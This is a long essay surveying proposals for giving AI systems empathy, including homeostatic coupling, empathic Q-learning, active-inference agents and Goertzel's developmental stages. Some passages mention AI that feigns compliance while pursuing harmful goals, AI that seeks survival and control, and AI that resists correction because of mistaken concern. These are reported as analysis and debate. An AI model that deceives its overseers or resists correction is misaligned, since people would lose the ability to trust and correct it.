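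This second advantage matters more as machines take on more varied work. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable interviews the psychologist Jonas Kaplan, who points out that a model flexible enough to do good things its designers did not anticipate can also do bad ones. Wyrick (2025) adds in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* that a very capable system could pretend to comply with rules imposed from outside while pursuing harmful goals. If so, the system would need the right goals as well as rules.

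This argument is about agents that learn and pursue goals, not rule-following robots like the Andersons'. Its best-known version is about agents more intelligent than people.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed in August 2025 that companies give AI systems "maternal instincts". As Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he expects any intelligent agent with goals to develop the further goals of staying alive and gaining control. He doubts that people could dominate such an agent once it was smarter than they are. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

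Hinton said more about how this control works in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution shaped mothers to look after their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton wants developers to build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves. He thinks such a system would keep its concern even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. If one "AI mother" went rogue, he would rely on the others to restrain it.

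The point about rewriting code holds for only one item on Hinton's list, concern for the baby's welfare. An agent that values the baby's welfare has a reason to keep valuing it, since the baby would be worse off otherwise. An agent that merely finds crying unbearable has no such reason, because going deaf would relieve it just as well as comforting the baby. Empathic concern therefore gives an agent a reason to preserve that concern, while affective empathy may not. An agent whose concern is mistaken would have the same reason to preserve it. For example, a machine convinced that no patient should ever refuse medicine would resist correction for the patients' sake.

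Hinton offers a model to aim at but does not say how to build it. The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a computer could have such instincts. Several researchers had already proposed ways to build something similar, mostly by starting with the machine's own needs.

### Machines with something to lose

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that in most work on artificial empathy, developers teach systems to recognise emotions and produce fitting responses but leave out affect. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a human sociopath can also learn to read and respond to other people's feelings without being moved by them. Crable notes that such a machine lacks even the sociopath's fear of what might happen to himself.

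Their remedy is to make machines vulnerable. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and co-author, had proposed with Kingson Man in 2019 that a machine could treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Such a machine would look after only itself. To be empathic, Damasio says, it must also behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

The comparison between machines without feeling and sociopaths fits only machines whose goals can conflict with people's welfare. Sociopaths do harm because they want things and other people are in the way. A tablet dispenser also feels nothing, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

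*Artificial consciousness* describes a design by the Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada in which empathy develops in stages, roughly as it might in a child. Asada first gives the robot a model of the nervous system for pain. He then adds a simulated mirror neuron system, named after brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal act. A robot with both could register something like pain when it saw someone hurt. Empathy could develop from this emotional contagion, and Asada treats empathy as the basis of a "proto-morality". He calls the wider programme "affective developmental robotics", which *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy* links to the hope of artificial empathy more genuine than programmed displays.

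Some working robots implement parts of this approach. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes one that Lim built with a colleague. It has physical states that can go wrong (a low battery resembles hunger, and an overheated motor resembles being too hot) and an artificial counterpart of the insula, a brain region that monitors the body and takes part in pain and empathy. It learned from caregivers who praised, forbade and comforted it. The idea is that words and expressions come to mean something to the robot because it encountered them while in good or bad states of its own. Lim and Yalçin call this a basic version. They also point out that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but nobody thinks it feels bad.

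They raise two objections to going further. The first is that building a robot that could feel pain might amount to inflicting pain on it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has, for a similar reason, called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050. The second is that an agent driven to reduce its own pain would have a survival instinct, and might try to remove whatever caused the pain, including the people who wanted its sympathy.

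This second objection reveals a disagreement among those who favor building empathy first. Hinton treats self-preservation as a danger that maternal care has to overcome, whereas Damasio and his colleagues would build self-preservation into machines and then extend it to others. Their plan is safe only if a machine gives enough weight to others' needs when they conflict with its own. The weight required depends on the situation, and a simulation can at least quantify it.

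### One agent's hunger in another agent's drive

Yoshida and Man built a minimal version of Damasio's plan, using a technique called homeostatic reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Usually the designer awards points for completing a task. In the homeostatic version, the agent has a bodily state, such as its energy, and a level at which that state ought to be. Its drive, *D*, measures how badly off it is. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

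r = β(D before − D after)

Here β is a scaling constant. Eating is rewarding to a hungry agent because it lowers *D*, but not to an agent already at its ideal level.

The main task imitates an experiment in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, a high-energy agent that gets no food has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low energy, and a low-energy agent stays low until it eats. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which does the same for the Partner. A trial ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

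Yoshida and Man define the drive as minus the natural logarithm of how desirable a state is. High energy has a desirability of 0.95, which gives a drive of about 0.05, and low energy has a desirability of 0.05, which gives a drive of about 3.00. They trained Possessors in four conditions, 20 times each. The conditions varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's need counted in the Possessor's drive. Where it did count, the Possessor's drive became

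D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

This is homeostatic coupling. The Partner's hunger raises a quantity that the Possessor is trying to lower.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's need | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To pass food rarely |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | To pass food rarely |
| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
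| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the Partner was hungry |

Only the coupled Possessors kept both agents going for long.

To see why, consider a single step in which the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. The figures below are calculated from Yoshida and Man's published parameters and are not results they report. If the Possessor eats, its own drive is 0.05 and the Partner's stays at 3.00. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls to 0.05, but the Possessor now has a 0.1 chance of going hungry, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

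| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A lower total is better. Without coupling, the Possessor eats the food because passing it would leave the Possessor worse off. With coupling, passing the food lowers the total from 1.55 to 0.37, and that decrease is the Possessor's reward.

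The weight of 0.5 is higher than this case requires. Passing exposes the Possessor to a 0.1 chance of hunger but is certain to end the Partner's hunger, so over a single step any weight above 0.1 is enough. When both are hungry, the Possessor will feed itself first at any weight below 1. Mild concern is enough to motivate help that requires little sacrifice, but helping may require more sacrifice outside the simulation.

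The table also shows that the cognitive condition was almost bound to fail, because observing the Partner's hunger changes none of the numbers in the uncoupled column. Yoshida and Man say that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor concerned only with its own state. The experiment therefore shows that an agent rewarded only for its own condition has no motive to help a partner that can give nothing back, which is a simple version of the empathy-first argument. It does not show that knowledge of another's need can never move an agent.

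In Yoshida and Man's two coupled conditions, a Possessor that could not observe the Partner's state kept the Partner alive by oversupplying it, while one that could observe that state gave food when the Partner needed it. Cognitive empathy made the help accurate, even though it could not motivate the Possessor to help.

They also moved the agents into larger worlds. In one, the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other end. In another, both agents roam a field, and at each step either may have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Without coupling, the agents did not help in either world. The field is the better test because an agent there might later need its partner, which gives it some self-interested reason to help. But that reason was weak, since the chance of an accident was only 1 in 2,000 per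 step.

A defender of explicit principles could accept all these results. The coupled drive is a weighted sum of two agents' conditions, much like the sum that the Andersons' program Jeremy calculates. Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that followed the rule "if you are fed and your partner is hungry, pass the food", though such an agent would probably have done well. Their experiment shows that the agent's objective has to include another's welfare in some form, but not that this form has to be a feeling.

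### Learning what another agent needs

In the simulations so far, the program gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level, but nurses don't get that information about their patients. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from the agent's energy level. They used the same network for both agents, assuming that animals of one species express their states in similar ways.

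The Possessor can observe both its own expression and its own energy, so it can learn a decoder that infers energy from expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the resulting estimate in its coupled drive. An expression that the Possessor shows when its own energy is low is therefore treated as a sign that the Partner's energy is low.

In the corridor, coupled pairs with a trained decoder survived for about 2,100 steps on average if the Possessor had only affective empathy, and for 2,600 to 2,800 if it had both kinds, compared with about 350 for pairs in which the Possessor used the expressions only as information. Unexpectedly, coupled pairs also lasted well over 1,000 steps with an untrained decoder, whose estimates should have been meaningless. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the simpler food-sharing task and cannot fully explain it. The estimates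 may still have risen and fallen with the Partner's energy, which could sometimes have been enough to make feeding worthwhile. Whatever the cause, the corridor results are weaker evidence that an agent has to read another's need correctly before it will help.

An earlier system also had its agent use itself as the model for others. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, extended a standard method in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Their agent also imagines the world with itself and the other agent in each other's places, and uses its own estimates to judge how good that would be. It then averages the two values:

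value = β × (own value) + (1 − β) × (value in the other's place)

In this formula, β stands for selfishness. At 1 the agent ignores everyone else, and at 0 it serves only the other's interests, as it imagines them. Bussmann and colleagues had the golden rule in mind.

In one of the two small worlds, a robot shares a room with a wandering cat. When they collide, their positions determine which of them gets hurt. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation, and its reward has no term for the cat. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which earned them more points because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed it less, since they had learned how bad such a collision was for themselves. They took longer to learn to survive, but eventually did so without harming the cat.

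In the other world, a robot and a human collect batteries, and each additional battery is worth less to its owner. The split was most equal when the robot's selfishness was set to 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than its share.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary agent with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat, and it too learned to harm the cat less. That explicit rule required the designers to think of cats in advance, which the empathic version did not. Once the empathic robot had learned that collisions hurt, it could apply the lesson to anything it could imagine changing places with.

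### Concern that is not returned

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can exploit each other, whereas the Partner in the food-sharing task could not take advantage of the Possessor. Two agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

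The agents use active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. For most purposes here, this amounts to maximising an expected payoff. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's payoff counts:

value = (1 − λ) × (own expected payoff) + λ × (partner's expected payoff)

Albarracin and colleagues call λ an empathy parameter, but specify that it represents empathic concern and that their agents do not share feelings. In each agent, a component separate from λ predicts what the partner will do and can learn about the partner's character from its moves.

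Pairs of agents that could learn to predict each other but had a λ of 0 never settled into cooperation, and defected together in 96% of rounds. Pairs with the same ability but a λ of 0.6 cooperated together in 95%. Better prediction helped only when agents already had some concern for each other. When one agent had a λ of 0.4 and its partner 0.7, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53%.

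For a single round, the amount of concern needed for cooperation follows from the payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates.

- If the agent cooperates, it expects 3*q*, and its partner expects 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is 5 − 2*q*.
- If the agent defects, it expects 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 4*q*, and its partner expects 1 − *q*.

Cooperating therefore costs the agent 1 + *q* and gives its partner 4 − *q*. It is worth doing when λ(4 − *q*) is greater than (1 − λ)(1 + *q*), which simplifies to

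λ > (1 + q)/5

An agent that only weighs the two payoffs will cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect if λ exceeds 0.2, but with one who is certain to cooperate only if λ exceeds 0.4. The threshold is lower for the defector because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 (from 1 to 0) and raises the partner's by 4 (from 1 to 5), while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. With a λ of 0.3, the agent would therefore cooperate with a partner who will probably defect and defect against one who will probably cooperate, which is the reverse of fair play.

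Over many rounds, each agent's predictions depend on what the other has done, and the agents choose with some randomness, so this condition does not mark the point at which pairs start to cooperate. When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other, both cooperated in 20% of rounds at a λ of 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. The λ needed also depended on the partner's level of concern, so no single value guarantees cooperation. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 counts the partner's need half as much as the agent's own, which corresponds to a λ of one third. That was more than enough for sharing food, but here it falls in the range where mutual cooperation was unreliable.

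Unequal concern leads to exploitation. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner whose λ was 0, while that partner defected. It ended up about 5 points per round worse off than its partner, the largest gap the game allows. It continued to cooperate because nothing in its design let it withdraw its concern, not because it misjudged its partner. In another test, it faced a player that always defected, predicted the defections almost perfectly, and cooperated anyway.

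Whether being open to exploitation is a fault depends on what the agent is for. A cooperator and a defector earn 5 points between them, while two defectors earn only 2, so the exploited agent still increases the total by cooperating. A care robot has no savings to lose, but the people it serves may lose out if one of them learns to exploit it. A patient who exaggerated his pain could keep the robot at his bedside all night while others waited.

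Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight λ fall when a partner keeps taking advantage, though they have not built this into the model. This would conflict with Hinton's proposal, which Zhao reports is for machines to care unconditionally, as a mother does regardless of her child's abilities. A baby gives little back, and people might have little to offer a superintelligent machine. Concern that depended on being returned would therefore fail in the case Hinton worries about. But unconditional concern invites exploitation in ordinary cases. To avoid both problems, an agent would have to distinguish a partner who can't reciprocate from one who won't, and a single weight can't represent that difference.

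Foresight can lead an agent to cooperate even when it has little concern for others. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in 95% when it looked one round further, because its partner would return the cooperation. Against partners like itself, whose moves depended little on its own, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation. So an agent may treat people well because it expects something in return. Those who want to build empathy first want agents to treat people well even when those people have nothing to offer.

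### What these small worlds leave out

These experiments all involve one agent and one other individual, whereas a ward has many patients with conflicting needs. Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing λ equally among everyone else, but have not tested this. An agent that kept half the weight for itself and split the rest among ten people would give itself ten times as much weight as each of them. Bussmann and colleagues point out that averaging people's interests is a utilitarian choice, and that attending to whoever is worst off would give a different morality. Empathy does not determine which is right. Equal weights would avoid the partiality that Hume saw in sympathy, but only because a designer chose to make them equal.

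Some conflicts concern a person's rights rather than amounts of need. Suppose a robot is coupled to a patient and her two children. She refuses her tablet, and her refusal distresses the children more than taking it would distress her. A sum of everyone's distress favours pressing her to take it. The sum has no term for her right to decide, whereas MedEthEx at least has a score for autonomy.

The methods for reading others also depend on the two parties being alike. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression, but two patients in equal pain may look quite different, and neither looks like a robot with a low battery. Bussmann and colleagues' robot judges another's situation by its own standards. They note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into the wall, but a cat would not. A robot that can't be nauseated would learn nothing about a patient's dread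 of her tablet by imagining itself in her bed. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the other party could signal when the robot guesses wrong, and that the robot could learn from people what they want. Both would make the robot rely more on cognitive empathy.

In the food-sharing world, a coupled agent also had no way to escape the Partner's distress, because the Possessor could lower its drive only by feeding someone. The experiment therefore did not test whether a coupled robot would turn its camera away from a distressed patient, or coax her to smile, instead of helping her.

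In each of these models, the designers set the amount of concern by hand. Albarracin and colleagues admit that their model can show the effects of concern but doesn't explain how it arises. They think an agent might acquire it through development, or a population through selection, which is close to what Asada and Hinton have in mind. Wyrick looked for an earlier step in the process by training small networks on a game designed to encourage cooperation. Some networks came to represent their own distress and another's in overlapping ways, especially when they were not too large and the game linked the two players' fortunes. Other researchers have tried to produce a similar overlap in language models by fine-tuning. Such overlap might help concern develop, but it does not determine how much weight another's need should get. Yoshida and Man chose a weight of one half, which amounts to the disputable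 principle that another's hunger counts half as much as one's own.

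## The case for developing reasoning and empathy together

MedEthEx lacked the empathy to judge whether dread was distorting a patient's decision, and the agents that shared food lacked a moral principle for judging how much another's hunger should count. In 2008, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed that a machine should develop empathy and moral reasoning together.

*Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems* was presented at a workshop after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI would be able to learn and reason about as wide a range of things as a person can. The paper combines Kohlberg's account of reasoning about justice with Gilligan's account of care. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014), a book chapter co-written with Bugaj and Joel Pitt, explains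 how the two should interact.

Kohlberg's and Gilligan's accounts both start with selfishness and end in similar places, with universal rights for Kohlberg and universal compassion for Gilligan. They differ most in the middle, where Gilligan's conventional level has no counterpart in Kohlberg's account. At that level, other people's feelings overwhelm a person so much that she neglects herself. Someone could reach it with only a crude idea of fairness, or could respect law and order without sacrificing much for anyone. Goertzel and colleagues think that moral reasoning and empathy develop together in psychologically healthy people, but warn that they could end up at very different levels in a machine, for example with sophisticated moral reasoning and very little empathy.

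### Four stages

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) lists the features of each stage. The table gives those that concern reasoning and empathy.

| Stage | What reasoning does | What empathy does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Shows no consistent regard for others' rights or intentions | Appears, but erratically |
| Conventional | Grasps fairness, rights, law and the Golden Rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you) | Works more consistently, especially towards those who resemble the agent or are in situations it has been in |
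| Mature | Shapes principles into a coherent system and decides when to act on empathy | Extends, with reason's help, to people and situations outside the agent's experience |
| Enlightened | Examines the agent's own biases and gives up on moral certainty | Extends to all sentient beings and can change the agent's deepest beliefs |

Suppose a patient is crying over a pill she has to take. A pre-ethical robot might comfort her one day and ignore her the next. A conventional robot knows that carers should comfort patients, but it does best with problems it has met before. A mature robot can work out why the pill frightens her, even if the fear is new to it, and can see that hiding the pill in her jam would be the wrong way to calm her. An enlightened robot would also examine its own motives, and might ask whether it wants to comfort her mainly because her crying is delaying its round. It will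 still lapse, and part of being at this stage is knowing that and watching for it.

According to Goertzel and colleagues, a machine can move from the pre-ethical to the conventional stage while its reasoning and its empathy improve largely separately. It can reach the mature stage only if each improves the other. To reach the enlightened stage, it must also apply both to itself, so that it can reason about its own mind and simulate it.

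### How each side helps the other

The chapter describes CogPrime, an AGI design. One component draws conclusions from uncertain information, and another simulates the outside world, with a part that specialises in simulating beings that feel. In this design, empathy means using that simulator to model someone else. A machine advances through Kohlberg's stages by drawing more complex inferences about rights and fairness, and through Gilligan's by gaining better control of the simulator.

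Reasoning extends empathy to unfamiliar cases. Goertzel and colleagues give the example of someone who has never been clinically depressed and finds it hard to empathise with people who are. She can recall her worst low mood, imagine it several times stronger and much longer, reason about what that would be like, and then empathise with the result. Reasoning also determines when to heed empathy. This depends on many uncertain facts about the situation, and the inference component's main strength is weighing such facts.

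Empathy helps reasoning with inference control, the problem of choosing the next logical step. A reasoning program can work forwards from what it knows or backwards from the question it wants to answer, and either way the possibilities multiply. If ten rules could apply at every step, there are 100,000 five-step arguments, and most of them don't help answer the question. Goertzel and colleagues expect experience to guide most of these choices, so a system should choose better as it makes more ethical judgements and watches others make them. When it still can't choose, it can simulate the people involved and follow the line of argument that the simulation makes seem important.

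For example, a patient might refuse her heart drug because yesterday's dose made her sick. MedEthEx needed the nurse to say whether such a refusal was fully autonomous, whereas a robot built like CogPrime would have to determine this itself.

The robot starts from the question of whether to accept the patient's refusal and works backwards. The answer depends on whether she understands the danger, whether anyone is pressuring her, and whether fear is controlling her decision. Each of these raises further questions, and the robot has no evidence about which to pursue, so it simulates her. When it imagines reminding her about her heart, the simulated patient still refuses, because she is thinking about being sick. When it imagines telling her that the doctor might be able to prevent the sickness, she hesitates. The robot now knows which question to pursue, and it asks the doctor about the nausea.

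The robot has never been sick, so it needs reasoning to simulate how the patient feels. It might start from patients it has watched after a bad dose, note how long they avoided whatever had made them ill, and adjust for what it knows about her. The simulation also shows that she would feel better at once if nobody mentioned the tablet again. Here the robot should put reasoning ahead of empathy, because missing the dose will probably do her severe harm. But if she understands the danger, hears what the doctor can do and still refuses, the robot should accept her answer.

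In this example, empathy changed what the robot asked about but did not change the standard for a valid refusal. This division of labour is attractive because people can still read and dispute the standard.

However, reasoning and empathy can share a mistake. If the robot wrongly concludes that the patient is panicking, it will simulate a panicking patient, and the simulation will direct its reasoning towards further signs of panic. It may never check whether she has calmly weighed the sickness against the danger. Because each component starts from the other's output, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

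The mechanism is also limited to cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone would feel. A robot could use this ability just as well to sell the patient expensive drugs. Any concern for the patient has to come from the system's goals, which the original pairing of Kohlberg and Gilligan did not address.

### From two abilities to six kinds of memory

Goertzel soon decided that reasoning and empathy were not enough. In a Yale talk summarised in *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy (from my Yale talk...)* (2009), he matched five kinds of memory to five kinds of ethical knowledge. On this view, Kohlberg's theory is mainly about declarative memory, which holds facts and statements, while Gilligan's is about memory for events and for bodily reactions. Goertzel and Pitt added a sixth kind, memory for goals, and argued that a mature mind must balance all six.

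They also described how each kind would work in OpenCog, their open-source AGI project. OpenCog stores its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network with weighted links.

| Memory | Ethical knowledge | How OpenCog was to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (events) | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | A teacher gives feedback on its choices in practice scenarios, and it starts out wanting the teacher's approval |
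| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | Another agent's emotion brings a representation of that emotion into focus, and the system learns to apply the pattern to strangers |
| Declarative (facts and statements) | Rational judgement | Designers supply some principles, the system derives others from its lessons, and probabilistic logic applies them to new situations |
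| Procedural (how to do things) | Good habits, even without a clear reason for them | Routines it has already evaluated in similar situations guide it in building new ones |
| Attentional (what to attend to) | Noticing when ethics matters | It stores patterns in which knowledge it used, when, and how important that was to its goals |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when an end justifies the means | It states some goals explicitly in uncertain logic, while others exist as habitual patterns of activity |

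The longer list deals with some objections that the two-part version did not. Attentional memory addresses the problem that a rule has no effect until an agent notices that it applies. Goertzel and Pitt expect these patterns to fade slowly, so a system with a good early education might resist later attempts to corrupt it, though a bad one would presumably be just as hard to undo.

OpenCog's sensorimotor memory comes closest to affective empathy, but it differs from Yoshida and Man's homeostatic coupling because another's distress draws OpenCog's attention without worsening its own state. Whether OpenCog then helps depends on its goals.

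People hold conflicting goals, drop them without warning and are often wrong about which ones they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt deliberately depart from human psychology by recommending that an AGI have a few stable top goals, which govern much of what it does and from which it works out its other goals. They suggest defining a goal through a network of related concepts instead of as a quantity, such as hunger, that has to stay above a threshold. They also recommend that one of the top goals be to understand the others better, including how they conflict.

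Goertzel and Pitt do not copy human empathy more closely because, they say, its roots lie in having a human body, including infants' physical contact with their parents and people's ability to synchronise their breathing. A machine with a plastic body or only a text window has none of this, so giving it a humanlike mind would produce something artificial anyway, with unpredictable results. Critics could reply that the human mind is at least known to support fairly ethical behaviour. Goertzel and Pitt answer that people often behave badly, especially when they have power over others and no oversight, and that nobody knows what a humanlike set of motives would do in a far more intelligent being.

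This is a reasonable argument for explicit goals, but it weakens the claim that a machine could develop as a child does. If touch and shared breathing give human empathy its force, a machine that only simulates other minds may come to understand people as well as someone at the mature stage does, without acquiring the concern that usually comes with that understanding.

### Lessons in sharing before lectures on justice

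Goertzel and colleagues are unsure whether people have an innate sense of fairness. They think designers could build one into an AGI but probably wouldn't need to, because the AGI could learn about rights and fairness from good teachers and a rich environment, much as it learns about number and mass.

Goertzel and Pitt argue that an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers will get little from instruction about the abstract nature of justice. It could store the sentences but would have nothing in its experience to connect them to. It should first learn everyday fairness, including how to balance fairness with empathy, and get used to applying abstract principles in other areas. Abstract ethics can then help it with hard cases.

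There is also a technical reason for this order. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel argued that we should not expect an agent to follow a principle until it has seen many examples of it in action. A logical system can draw analogies from these examples and use them to help rule out unpromising lines of inference. For example, a robot that has watched nurses handle fifty refusals has a better idea of what to check first when it encounters another.

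Teachers must also follow their own principles where the AGI can see them. Bugaj and Goertzel worry that a machine that learns by imitation would learn hypocrisy from people who don't do what they preach. Goertzel and Pitt worry a little less about inconsistency. A teacher who insists on honesty but praises a gift they dislike may be showing the AGI a subtlety it had missed, provided that the AGI can ask about it.

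When the AGI makes a moral judgement, the teacher should reward or reproach it and explain why. This resembles inductive discipline, in which parents correct a child by explaining how the act affected someone else. The teacher should also use more than words. They can act out a scene for episodic memory, demonstrate an action for procedural memory, point out what matters for attentional memory, and say what they are trying to achieve for intentional memory.

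Goertzel and Pitt planned to begin in a computer game, with human players as the teachers. The AGI would talk and act with the players, watch how they treated one another, and see what they praised or scolded each other for. Later it might learn from large numbers of people online, giving more weight to those whom others accept socially. One sign of acceptance might be how often other players return to interact with someone, but that measures popularity, which is a risky guide to character. Learning from many people also has risks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages after users taught it to.

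### What the team built, and what later results suggest

This moral education was not yet working in 2012. The OpenCog team was running agents in a virtual world, using the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. The agents had demands for energy, certainty (which encouraged them to explore) and company. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that they did not choose these demands to make the agents friendly and were mainly studying how the demands interacted. Human teachers were planned but not yet involved. Goertzel and Pitt report no experiment in which an agent moved from one stage to the next, and no test to show which stage it had reached.

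Goertzel and colleagues present their account as one possible path to an ethically advanced AGI, and admit that it does not explain in detail how to build one. They predict that an AGI could progress through the stages more reliably than people do, because its builders could look inside it and find its mistakes. This depends on the AGI storing its knowledge in a form that people can read. People could read much of the AtomSpace, but not the billions of numbers inside a language model.

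Experiments on language models give some indirect support to the teaching advice. Kutasov and colleagues found that showing a model good behaviour worked much better when the examples included reasons. In the trading-voyage experiments by Baines and colleagues, a written principle affected behaviour more when accompanied by demonstrations, and a small number of contrary examples largely cancelled its effect, roughly as one would expect from the warning about hypocritical teachers. These studies support the claim that principles, reasons and examples work better together, but they don't test the four stages or the two-way mechanism, because they did not compare different orders of teaching and their models had no separate simulator for empathy. The stage tests that researchers have since given to language models don't test these ideas either, because they grade arguments about dilemmas without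 showing what produced them.

### Disputes about the stages themselves

Goertzel and Bugaj's four stages share the problems of the theories they draw on, including a long dispute over sex differences. Gilligan's criticism led many people to expect that women would score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found that such differences were rare, and that some of them could have reflected differences in education or employment. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men, and justice reasoning slightly less. These findings weaken the idea that men and women have separate moralities, but Goertzel and Bugaj's theory does not depend on that idea. If most people use both kinds of reasoning, a theory of moral development should include both, as theirs does.

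Culture is a more serious difficulty. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries and found Kohlberg's lower stages almost everywhere, but post-conventional reasoning was uncommon and did not appear in the traditional village societies. Critics concluded that the highest stages describe the values of educated city dwellers rather than the natural end of moral development. The same criticism applies to the four stages. Their upper half draws on Kant's categorical imperative, and Goertzel and colleagues cite Buddhism as an example of how deep compassion and careful reasoning can go together. The theory's designers admire these ideals, which may be good ones for a machine, but they need to defend them on their merits, because placing them at the end of a developmental sequence doesn't show that they are right.

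The psychologist Elliot Turiel challenged the order of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, because Kohlberg thought that people could fully separate morality from convention only at the higher levels. Turiel and his colleagues asked young children whether an act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children of three or four tended to answer that wearing pyjamas to school would then be fine, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Turiel concluded that children develop moral and conventional thinking side by side, as separate domains, and that morality does not grow out of obedience to convention.

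If he is right, the plan for OpenCog's early lessons has a weakness. A pupil that wants its teacher's approval gets the same signal for hitting someone as for breaking the dress code, because the teacher disapproves of both. It could easily learn that hitting is fine whenever the teacher permits it. Explaining the reasons for each rule would help, since only hitting hurts anyone. It would also help if the pupil responded to the victim's pain regardless of what the teacher thought, as those who start from empathy recommend.

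### Asking instead of imagining

In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, Cox (2015) shares Goertzel and Pitt's aim of making a friendly AGI more likely but thinks mainstream ethics is a poor thing to teach it. His objections apply to the four stages, which he does not discuss.

Cox complains that mainstream ethics assumes a single reasoner who works out the answer alone from a principle and the facts of a case. He describes a class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked students whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to save four dying ones who each need a different organ. A student suggested taking the organs from one of the four dying patients instead. Sandel found the idea interesting but said it spoiled the point of the example. Cox thinks people faced with a dilemma ought to look for more options, as the student did. Kohlberg's interviews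 had the same fault as Sandel's class, and Gilligan's Amy was right to resist the choice she was given.

Cox also objects to the Golden Rule, which is central to both conventional and mature ethics in the four stages. It works among people with similar wants, such as children in a kindergarten. Between people who differ, it can lead each to impose his own preferences, as many nineteenth-century missionaries did. Imagining oneself in the other person's place is not enough to prevent this, because people often imagine it wrongly. Cox instead proposes a "Rainbow Rule", that we should treat others as they want to be treated. He thinks the best way to find out what they want is usually to ask them.

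A good objection to the depression example is that some people with severe depression describe feeling numb, not very sad. Someone who imagines depression as five times her own worst sadness will vividly picture the wrong condition, and the effort may make her more confident in it. For the same reason, the robot with the stalled inference should often talk to the patient before it simulates her. Conversation could also break the loop in which a mistaken inference and a mistaken simulation confirm each other.

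Goertzel and his co-authors have partial replies. Bugaj and Goertzel knew that the Golden Rule fails when people take it literally. A parent who changes a baby's nappy does not want the baby to change hers. She can apply the rule more abstractly, by giving the help she would want if she were helpless. Goertzel and Pitt also want people with opposed views to explore possible futures together and agree on values for an AGI to adopt, which is close to what Cox means by dialogue. But they recommend this mainly for choosing the machine's top goals, and conversation plays a much smaller part in their account of how the machine then judges a particular case.

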